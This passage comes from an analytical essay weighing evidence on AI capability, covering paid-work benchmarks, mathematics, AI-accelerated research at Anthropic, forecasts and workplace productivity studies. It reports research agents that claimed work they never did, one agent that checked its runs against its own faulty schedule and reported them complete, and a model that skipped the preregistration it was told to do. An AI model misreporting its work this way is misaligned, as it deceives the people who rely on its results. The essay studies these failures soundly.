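The RLI covers only part of a freelancer's job. It starts after the client has written a complete brief, ends when the freelancer delivers the files, and leaves out projects that depend on talking to the client. A freelance designer also finds clients, works out what they want, persuades them to drop bad ideas and revises the design after they have seen it. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* makes the same point about employees. It describes Fable 5.2 as almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but notes that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs.

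The share of projects an AI completes can also differ from the share of the money it earns. In the first round, Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these were mostly cheaper ones, worth only $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%.

A client also has to find out which projects the AI has done well. The RLI's score comes from judges who could compare each project with a finished professional version, which a real client doesn't have. Unlike repeat success rates, the score doesn't measure how often the AI would succeed if it repeated the same project.

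Even a client who could recognise bad work perfectly might not save money by giving every project to the AI first and paying a freelancer to redo the failures. By the delegation rule, she saves only if running the AI and checking its work cost less than the success rate times the freelancer's price. For the median $200 project, that limit was about $32 at Fable 5's success rate in July, and would be about $83 at the rate Anthropic reports for Fable 5.2. The researchers allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project. Many runs presumably cost less, but delegating a typical project in July would still have made little sense. For a project at the average price of $633, the limits are $100 and $261, so larger projects could become worth delegating before smaller ones.

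This calculation may understate the threat to freelancers, because it assumes that clients insist on professional quality. Some clients would accept a slightly worse logo for $20 instead of $200, and the designer would lose the work even though the RLI counts that logo as a failure.

The losses could also be very uneven. If agents complete 41% of projects, they might complete nearly all of the simple logos and sound effects and almost none of the long animations. An illustrator who lives on small commissions could lose most of her income while an animator loses nothing. The number of people affected depends on what clients buy next. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that demand for freelance work is shifting, with larger budgets for projects that involve AI.

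## Evidence on superhuman ability and AI-driven research

Tests of paid work measure AI only up to a professional's standard, so evidence on superhuman ability comes mainly from mathematics, unsolved scientific problems and the AI companies' own research. Errors matter much more in some of these areas than in others.

### Why errors matter less when answers are easy to check

Suppose a system can prove an open conjecture in one attempt out of twenty, and the attempts are independent. Its repeat success rate is very low, since the chance of three successes in a row is 1 in 8,000. But a mathematician needs only one proof, and if she runs the system a hundred times, the chance that at least one proof is correct is 99.4%.

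She still has to find the correct proof among the wrong ones. If reading a proof takes her two days, she will spend 40 days on average finding one that works. A proof assistant such as Lean removes most of that work, so failed attempts use up little besides computing time. Lean is a programming language in which the author writes the theorem and every step of the proof as code, and a small program accepts the proof only if each step follows logically from what came before.

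If checking an answer is free and perfectly reliable, delegating a task to an AI is worth the money whenever a run costs less than the success rate times the price of a person's work. That price is very high for a problem nobody has solved, so even a 0.1% success rate can be good value.

The check has to be nearly perfect. Suppose it wrongly accepts one bad answer in a hundred. If the system is right in 5% of its attempts, about 84% of the accepted answers are correct. If the problem is so hard that the system is right only once in a thousand attempts, about 9% are correct. Human referees and AI judges make far more mistakes than that, so repeated attempts work best where a tool like Lean can check the answers. Lean confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement. A person still has to make sure that the statement matches what mathematicians meant and decide whether the theorem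 was worth proving.

Unreliability is therefore a poor argument against the claim that AI can produce mathematics beyond the best mathematicians. But that ability would be much narrower than what the company leaders mean by superhuman AI, because no program can confirm that a diagnosis or a merger plan is right.

### Mathematics, puzzles and a combined index

Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of original math problems whose answers a program can check. Its hardest level, Tier 4, is meant to resemble research. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the best models.

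The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, from June 2026, has 43 problems, and the update that produced it addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Wrong answer keys lower scores, so the correction explains some of the rise, but probably not much. Even if the errors were spread evenly and each caused a right answer to be marked wrong, the original 5% would have been only about 9% on an error-free test.

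The FrontierMath problems already had known answers, whereas OpenAI presents the 722 manuscripts it published on 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, as new mathematics. An unreleased model wrote them. Many come with a Lean proof, so the only open question about those is whether the formal statement is the right one. OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that the collection includes a proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, for a special family of objects, and that this proof did not follow the standard procedure. The figure of 722 is OpenAI's own count of manuscripts. The number of theorems that other mathematicians have accepted will be smaller for some time, at least because they must first read the proofs.

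ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can work out the rules and goal of small game-like environments by trying things, without instructions. People can solve all of the environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September.

On the same day, the foundation recorded a second score for Astra of 99.9%. The two scores differ entirely because of the software around the model. The lower score came from the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model. The higher one came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for controlling what stays in the model's context as the record of a long game grows. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation treats 62.7% as the fair comparison with other models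 and says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI. OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the test. The higher score is a reasonable measure of whether AI can play these games at all, but the lower one is the right one for measuring the trend since March.

Models soon score near the maximum on individual tests, so Epoch's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests to compare models on one scale, even if they took different ones. The best public model scored 125.8 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 142.3 in December 2024 (o1), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (Astra). Epoch estimates that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Progress on this measure is fast, and faster than before 2024, but it has been fairly steady among public models since then.

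### Problems that scientists set from their own work

Most science has no equivalent of Lean. As a substitute, *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, used criteria that scientists set in advance. The researchers recruited ten scientists, nearly all from US Department of Energy laboratories, who proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions that a good follow-up would have to meet. One proposed follow-up was to measure how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails.

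Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, producing 135 papers. Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, could search the internet, had no time limit and could return to its work for up to five further rounds. The agents also saw every condition the judge would later apply. A paper counted as valid only if it met all the conditions in three groups: integrity (for example, its numbers had to match the experiment records), completeness and scientific success.

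None of the 135 papers was valid, and 114 failed the integrity check.

| Agent | Integrity conditions met | Papers that met all of them | Conditions on content and deliverables met | Papers that met at least 90% of the success conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 11 of 15 | 84% | 4 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 4 of 15 | 80% | 3 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 6 of 15 | 75% | 3 of 15 |
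| Claude Fable 5 | 67% | None | 71% | 2 of 15 |
| Five other agents | 54–65% | None | 44–67% | None |

The zero is partly due to strict marking. In 128 of the papers, required files or records, such as a timestamped plan written before the experiment ran, were missing or inadequate. A scientist might forgive that, but would be less forgiving of the 83 papers that missed the scientific targets or the 68 that claimed work the agent had never done.

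Some of those false claims began as careless checking. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of methods at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to check for missing runs against that faulty schedule, so the program reported 41 out of 41 runs complete even though four planned runs were missing. Lee and colleagues reviewed the records of 64 papers by hand and found that the agent had been too lenient with its own work in 58. For any given agent, longer runs produced no better papers than short ones.

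GPT-6 Astra was both a contestant and the judge of all the papers. If it favours its own work, its lead is exaggerated, but such bias can't explain why it failed all 15 of its own papers. Ordinary judging errors are a bigger worry. Inc. Russia reports that the scientists agreed with the judge every time on the direction of the research but only about two thirds of the time on its scientific quality. Strict marking magnifies such errors because one failed condition fails the whole paper. A judge that wrongly failed 1% of conditions would reject about 40% of perfect papers with fifty conditions. The pass rate of exactly zero therefore deserves less weight than the false claims, which the researchers could trace in the agents' records.

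Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering themselves. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results as conference reviewers would and rejected both. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that the agents could build and run the experiments and still make little scientific progress.

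*Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of misattributed numbers in AI-written papers, cites an earlier benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases inspected. Lean automatically rejects a failed proof, but a paper with fabricated or invalid results looks successful until someone compares it with the code. A scientist who ran the agent a hundred times would therefore have a hundred plausible papers to check.

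Newer agents had more papers that passed the integrity check. Claude Opus 5 had none and Opus 5.5 had four, while GPT-5.6 Sol had six and its successor Astra had eleven. The test included neither Fable 5.2 nor the latest version of Astra, so the results cover the summer's models and could soon be out of date.

### Jagged ability

An AI system has *jagged ability* if it performs at expert level on some tasks but fails others that people find no harder. One example is a system that has mastered research-level problems in mathematics but can't report its own experiments accurately. In April 2025, Ethan Mollick, a business professor at Wharton, called the best models of the time "Jagged AGI" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He described them as superhuman in some areas but unreliable enough that people needed expertise to work out where to trust them.

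In November 2026, Mollick judged Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" AGI for work on a computer. Its abilities are still uneven, he writes in One Useful Thing, but the unevenness is harder to describe because it no longer consists of simple errors or hallucinations. He asked the model to find an unsolved question in entrepreneurship research and write a paper on it. It chose to study the effect of changing the fee for registering a company. When Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1, registrations rose by about 17%, and when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50, they fell by about as much. Later records showed no comparable change in business activity, which suggests that the extra companies did little. Mollick rates the work above what he'd expect from a second-year doctoral student.

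The paper also runs to 182 pages, because the model responded to each criticism by adding a new analysis and never cut anything. Mollick had told it to preregister the study (publish the plan before seeing the results), but it didn't, and it wrote some of the plans after earlier results had come in. In another test, the model rebuilt a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick and other AI models found no major errors, but the model hadn't detected that its first version was dull, which Mollick called "a brutal slog".

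These demonstrations come from one enthusiast with early access to the model, and most were single attempts. They are good evidence of capability but almost no evidence of reliability. Mollick admits that nobody has fully checked the paper. Anthropic also claims in its announcement that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics, and TheZvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* repeats the claim.

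Jagged ability counts against any claim that AI is superhuman today, because the definition requires strength in nearly every field. It is weaker evidence about 2028. In One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, Mollick borrows the term "reverse salient" for a single weak component that holds back a whole system. People may conclude that AI will never manage a task when only one such component is holding it back, and performance can improve sharply once developers fix it. His example is a Google image generator that improved greatly when Google combined it with a model that could plan the picture and look things up.

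The weakness in judgement may be harder to fix. Epoch found it in its own office tasks, METR when it asked models to design evaluations, and Mollick in the bloated paper. Developers can most easily train models on tasks that a program can grade, and deciding whether a paper should have been a quarter of the length isn't one of them. That is probably why models have improved so much faster at mathematics than at judgement.

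### AI that speeds up AI research

The earliest predicted dates for superhuman AI depend on AI speeding up AI research. If it does, AI will improve faster than past trends imply, and its persistent weaknesses could disappear sooner.

Most figures on AI-driven research come from the AI companies. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, meaning that Claude carries out the work under human supervision. Anthropic defined the measure, supplied the data and used its own models to rate the work. TheZvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Six months of ratings are weak evidence for that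 forecast. According to Faster, Please!'s *What story is Fable telling about the state of AI?*, Anthropic also says its engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, and neither this figure nor the 26% estimate measures how fast the models improve.

Anthropic has formally committed to extra precautions once its models cross a threshold, which is improving at twice the best sustained pace from before AI contributed much, provided that AI plausibly caused the change. In its August risk report, the company said it had not reached that point, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor.) By early November, the company said in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet"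 the threshold.

An outside check on this appeared the same week, after METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

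The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which includes three unreleased models. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval understates the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on METR's method, and that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR suggests that the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would mean some of the acceleration is not real, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Epoch's own index of public models has risen a steady 14 points a year with no comparable acceleration, though it leaves out the unreleased models.

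METR is confident that Anthropic's use of more computing power for training did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%. Readers can't check this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

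The company has an incentive to exaggerate its progress because it is about to sell shares, but also to play it down because crossing the threshold obliges it to tighten its security and monitoring. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. According to TheZvi, METR's staff hadn't expected a large acceleration, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain what they found.

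Employees told METR that the speed-up comes mainly from AI assisting researchers, and much less from AI working alone. The AI is unreliable, but experts in this field can test much of its output by running it. The need for checking, which sceptics emphasise, therefore doesn't prevent AI from accelerating its own development. But the measured gains are also on well-specified tasks, which a program or a model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that messier work may not have sped up as much, so the acceleration may be improving AI mostly at the tasks it already does best.

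### Whether the speed-up feeds on itself

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, calculates how much AI must be helping researchers if overall progress is now twice as fast. Cotra attributes progress to better methods and to more computing power for training. If each used to contribute half of the progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, researchers must find better methods three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed, because half of 3 plus half of 1 is 2. If methods used to contribute two thirds, researchers must find them 2.5 times as fast.

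Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, output is proportional to the square root of their product, so tripling output with the same computing power takes nine times the labour. Cotra estimates that tripling output takes four to nine times the labour, then raises this to about ten because researchers find the easiest ideas first.

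Her figure is close to employees' own estimates. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic staff for its small sample and framing, and noted that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Her calculation also relies on several assumed inputs, so its agreement with the polls only weakly confirms either figure.

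Cotra infers that progress could compound very quickly, and that a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. But her arithmetic also gives a reason for caution. If doubling the pace takes about ten times the labour, then with the half-and-half split, quadrupling the original pace would require methods to improve seven times as fast, which would take 49 times the labour, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. AI may well supply that labour, since the productivity gain that employees report has doubled in a few months. But some of the work will also need experiments, which extra labour can't replace.

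The loop accelerates if each improvement in the models speeds up research enough to produce a larger one, as when a 10% gain leads to another 12%. If a 10% gain leads to only another 5%, and that to another 2.5%, the total gain approaches 20% and the effect dies away. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He thinks METR's findings strengthen the first link considerably and the others less. A doubled pace rules out some economists' view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop the process at the outset, but the shortage could still take effect later.

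Davidson therefore moved a long way towards expecting AI to automate AI research soon, but only moderately towards expecting a runaway acceleration afterwards. That distinction seems right. METR saw no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months, but it changed its view several times as it received more data and isn't confident in its current one. Companies might also choose to go slower, as Amodei urged the industry to do in September.

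### Independent forecasts and their record

Forecasters outside the companies disagree by more than two decades, largely because they are predicting different things.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a set of tests that includes a conversation test, a school exam and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026, "first general AI system" | One system passes harder versions and can also direct a robot to assemble a model car | October 2032 |
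| AI Impacts, survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, 2026 | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

Metaculus is a public forecasting site, and superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The later dates are later largely because they require AI to outperform professionals in every occupation. If AI's ability stays uneven, it could do so in nine tenths of occupations many years before the last one, and the institute's criterion would remain unmet until then. In one respect the criterion requires less than superhuman ability, since a 90th-percentile accountant is not among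 the world's best. Passing Metaculus's easier set of tests, however, would provide little evidence about whether AI could do an accountant's job.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is among the faster scenarios. It described AI automating its own research during 2027 and reaching superintelligence around the end of that year, although its authors presented this as one plausible path and several of them expected it to take longer. TheZvi says the acceleration that METR found is several months ahead of that scenario. Faster, Please! reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to create its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. That would be a milestone in AI research, but other fields might lag behind.

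Recent forecasts of technical progress have mostly been too slow. When AI Impacts asked researchers the same question in 2022, their median answer was 2060, but a year later it was 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the subject closely, had expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to TheZvi.

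Those misses are a reason to give less weight to the 2050 median, at least as a forecast of what AI will be able to do in fields where answers are easy to check. They are a weaker reason to accept 2027, because almost all the misses concern benchmarks, while the institute's question is about whole occupations. None of the forecasts in the table reflects METR's November findings, which have since led several forecasters to move their dates earlier.

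## Experiments and field studies with people at work

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them, and people in many other jobs use it the same way. They ask for a draft, then check and fix it. Benchmarks leave out the time spent checking and fixing, but studies of people at work include it because they measure what a person finishes with AI's help. If a system prepares the bookkeeper's forty payments in a minute and she spends two hours correcting them, it has saved her time only if the job used to take longer than that. AI's unreliability therefore appears in these studies mostly as lost time. Errors that workers miss don't appear unless the researchers also track what happens to the finished work.

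### METR's trial with experienced programmers

The best-known experiment, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), ran between February and June 2025 with 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were large and open source, so anyone could read the code and propose changes. Each programmer listed real jobs, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the programmer could use AI for that job. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The 246 jobs took two hours on average, and the recorded times included any corrections a reviewer asked for afterwards.

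Jobs took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to cut the time by 24% on average, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists who forecast the result predicted a 39% saving, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

The programmers had a fair idea of which jobs would take a long time, as their forecasts for individual jobs had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they were wrong about how AI would affect those times. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster.

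Screen recordings show that the programmers spent 9% of their time, or about 11 minutes of a 119-minute job, reviewing and cleaning up AI output. They also had to write prompts and wait for answers. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was larger on jobs they knew well, which makes sense because someone who already knows how to fix a bug gains little from the AI's draft but still has to read it.

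Programmers doing less familiar work may have done better with AI, even with older tools. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers a complex task and found that AI cut the time by about 21%, though with a wide confidence interval. Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from their result, and expected that more reliable models could reverse it. Their trial is still good evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them, but it is out of date as a measure of how much AI helps programmers today.

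### Why METR couldn't repeat the trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who together contributed more than 800 tasks. This time AI seemed to speed up their work. The estimated time saving was 18% for the returning programmers, with a confidence interval from a 38% saving to a 9% slowdown, and 4% for the new ones, with an interval from a 15% saving to a 9% slowdown.

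METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

Leaving a few tasks out of a study can hide most of the time AI saves. Suppose a programmer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 5%, and one twenty-hour task that it cuts to two hours. AI reduces her total by about half, from 38 hours to about 19. If she keeps the long task out of the study, the researchers see a saving of 5%.

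METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to work without AI. Some participants ran several agents at once and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. Another participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates a speedup of about 20%, but it deliberately uses assumptions that raise the estimate, and its author doesn't offer this as a best guess.

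METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its own data very weak evidence of how much. The refusals show that many programmers value AI highly, but not that it saves them time, since the programmers in the first trial wrongly thought it did. The same caution applies to company surveys. The technology publisher O'Reilly reports that 132 Anthropic engineers surveyed by the company in late 2025 put their productivity gain at 50%.

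### A company that set out to double its output

Studies based on company records avoid the problem of recruiting volunteers. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told his engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a batch of code changes that a programmer submits for checking, and merging it means accepting it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and about 196,000 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

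Pull requests per active developer rose to 2.09 times their earlier level. Not all of that rise is due to AI, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's monthly output after she started using AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. If her output rose by 50% while theirs rose by 10%, they would attribute an increase of about 36% to AI (1.5 ÷ 1.1). Their main estimate is that AI use at its April 2026 level multiplied a developer's output by 1.46.

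The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. Developers chose when to start using the tools, and the keenest may have changed their habits at the same time. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14% and 18%, and neither figure is statistically significant. He and colleagues argue that the gain grows with use and that these methods wrongly attribute it to the passage of time. The company also had nearly ideal conditions, with unlimited access to AI tools and many new projects. Adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. The gain in older repositories was 12% and not statistically significant, which fits METR's finding of a slowdown on mature projects.

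People may try to game a public target, for example by splitting one change into three. The study by He and colleagues found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. Spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, reached $856 per developer in April 2026, or roughly $19 per pull request.

The checking changed more than the writing did:

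| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that reviewers merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The median reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Because there were more reviewers, the number of pull requests that received a written comment rose by about two thirds, far less than the total. If the earlier review rate of 89% held in early 2025, 11 of every 100 pull requests went without human review then. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early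 2025, and about 99 of those 310 went without human review.

It is hard to tell whether quality suffered. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that failed to merge rose from 9% to 15%. The share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Pull requests that fixed bugs grew faster than those that added features, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or came from the new AI-written code. These measures would probably have revealed a sudden collapse in quality, but they could easily miss a security hole or code that will be hard to understand in two years.

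After adjusting for size, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month. By contrast, *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got theirs approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did.

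With a multiplier of 1.46, a company that wanted no more pull requests than before could produce them with about two thirds of its developers. But this company tripled its total output while output per developer doubled, so its number of active developers must have grown by about half, perhaps partly because managers went back to writing code.

### From written code to software that people use

Pull requests are an intermediate step toward released software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, through to the software they released. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Autocomplete tools suggest code as the developer types, interactive agents write and edit code with the developer,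 and autonomous agents work on a task independently and submit a finished pull request.

The first two kinds of tool had these effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Releases (published versions) | +10% | +20% |

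Using autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together raised commits by about 180%. Releases rose by about 30%, but this figure leaves out autonomous agents, which can't publish a release themselves. The fair comparison is therefore with the 140% rise in commits from autocomplete and interactive agents.

Even that comparison somewhat overstates AI's benefit. The averages give equal weight to an occasional programmer who goes from one commit a week to three and a full-time one who goes from 20 to 32. The most active quarter of developers made 62% more commits with interactive agents, compared with 217% for the least active. Weighted by each group's normal output, the gain is closer to 70% than to 109%. Developers may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, which could inflate the estimate. To check for this bias, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on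 Docker, a popular tool without AI, and found a lasting rise of 23%. Some of that rise may be a real benefit of Docker, so 23% is an upper limit on the bias.

They attribute the shrinking gains to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing, testing and deciding what to publish. Suppose writing code takes 40% of the work behind a release and AI makes it 2.4 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. The total work then falls to 77% of what it was, and the same people can produce 30% more releases. If AI wrote the code instantly, they could still produce only 67% more.

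These results are compatible with those of He and colleagues. Both teams found a large rise in pull requests, and the gains in Demirer's data shrink mostly before and after that stage. He and colleagues didn't measure releases or customers' use of the product. The company they studied also used software for much of its reviewing, which loosened one of the human constraints. If other firms can do the same safely, growth in releases could catch up with growth in code. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as AI takes over later stages.

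The results look worse for use than for releases. The number of new apps on Apple's store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months didn't rise. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. Downloads of new Android apps and Chrome extensions didn't rise either. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not find them because they have no more time for apps than before. The data can't show which explanation is right, and they exclude software that companies build for their own use.

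The two teams disagree about why the gains grow. He and colleagues found that they rose with each developer's accumulated use of AI, which would suggest that people and firms learn slowly. Demirer and colleagues found that the gain among early adopters of Claude Code levelled off, then jumped when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Autocomplete users, whose model stayed the same, showed no such rise. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better models matter more than practice. He and colleagues couldn't separate the two effects, because model releases coincided with a steep rise in use across the company. The disagreement matters for forecasts because a better model could raise output at many firms within weeks, while learning would spread the change over years.

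In *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article for MIT's business school, Eastwood draws on the findings to advise firms to make programming teams smaller, and to retrain or hire people for the later stages where work piles up. Following that advice would reduce the number of people writing code, but not necessarily the number employed.

### Advertisements and consulting

Far fewer people outside software leave such detailed records of their work, so researchers there rely more on experiments. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people to work either with another person or with an AI agent on advertisements for a think tank. The teams made 11,024 ads. Ju and Aral had people rate the ads and ran them on X, where they appeared about five million times.

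People working with AI each made 50% more ads than people in human teams and wrote better text, but the human teams produced better images. Output per person can mislead, because if the human teams had two members, one person with an AI made about three quarters as many ads as two people without one. A client who needed a fixed number of ads would still need a third fewer people. The ratings measure quality, but a dull image isn't the kind of error that costs an employer money later.

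*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with consultants, comes closer to measuring such errors. It tested how AI's uneven abilities affect the professionals who work with it. Brody (2025), in *Does AI Actually Increase Productivity?*, reports that 758 employees of Boston Consulting Group took part and that AI helped only with certain tasks. According to He and colleagues' summary, people performed worse with AI on tasks beyond its abilities. A professional in charge of the work therefore won't necessarily catch the AI's mistakes. The delegation rule includes the share of failures that a checker catches, and an employer who assumes this share is close to 100% may be badly wrong.

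### Work that someone else has to repair

AI can save one employee time but make a colleague lose more. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* uses the word "workslop" for AI-generated material that looks good but lacks substance, such as a long report that leaves the reader to do the thinking. BetterUp, which sells workplace coaching, surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers with Stanford's Social Media Lab in August and September 2025. About 40% said they had received workslop in the past month.

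Recipients of workslop estimated that each instance took them 1 hour and 51 minutes to deal with, about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had done the work without AI. BetterUp converts this into $186 per employee per month, and more than $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 workers. The two figures are consistent only if the $186 applies to the 40% who received workslop. If it applied to everyone, the annual cost would be about $22 million. The monthly cost averaged over the whole workforce is closer to $74 per employee.

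All of these numbers depend on memory and guesswork. The recipients had to judge whether a colleague had used AI, how long the repair took and how long the work would have taken otherwise. METR's programmers got the last kind of estimate wrong even for their own work, and the recipients were making it about someone else's. Annoyance could have pushed the recipients' estimates up, as enthusiasm pushed the programmers' down. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) adds that employees were writing bad memos and slides long before AI, and the survey didn't measure how much of that AI replaced. It also didn't count AI-assisted work that was good enough to go unnoticed. BetterUp advertises its own product as the remedy.

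The survey does identify extra work for colleagues that the other studies can miss. If a programmer finishes in half the time but a reviewer spends an extra hour working out what the code does, a study of only the programmer's hours would count the time saved and leave out the reviewer's extra hour.

### From assisted work to unsupervised work

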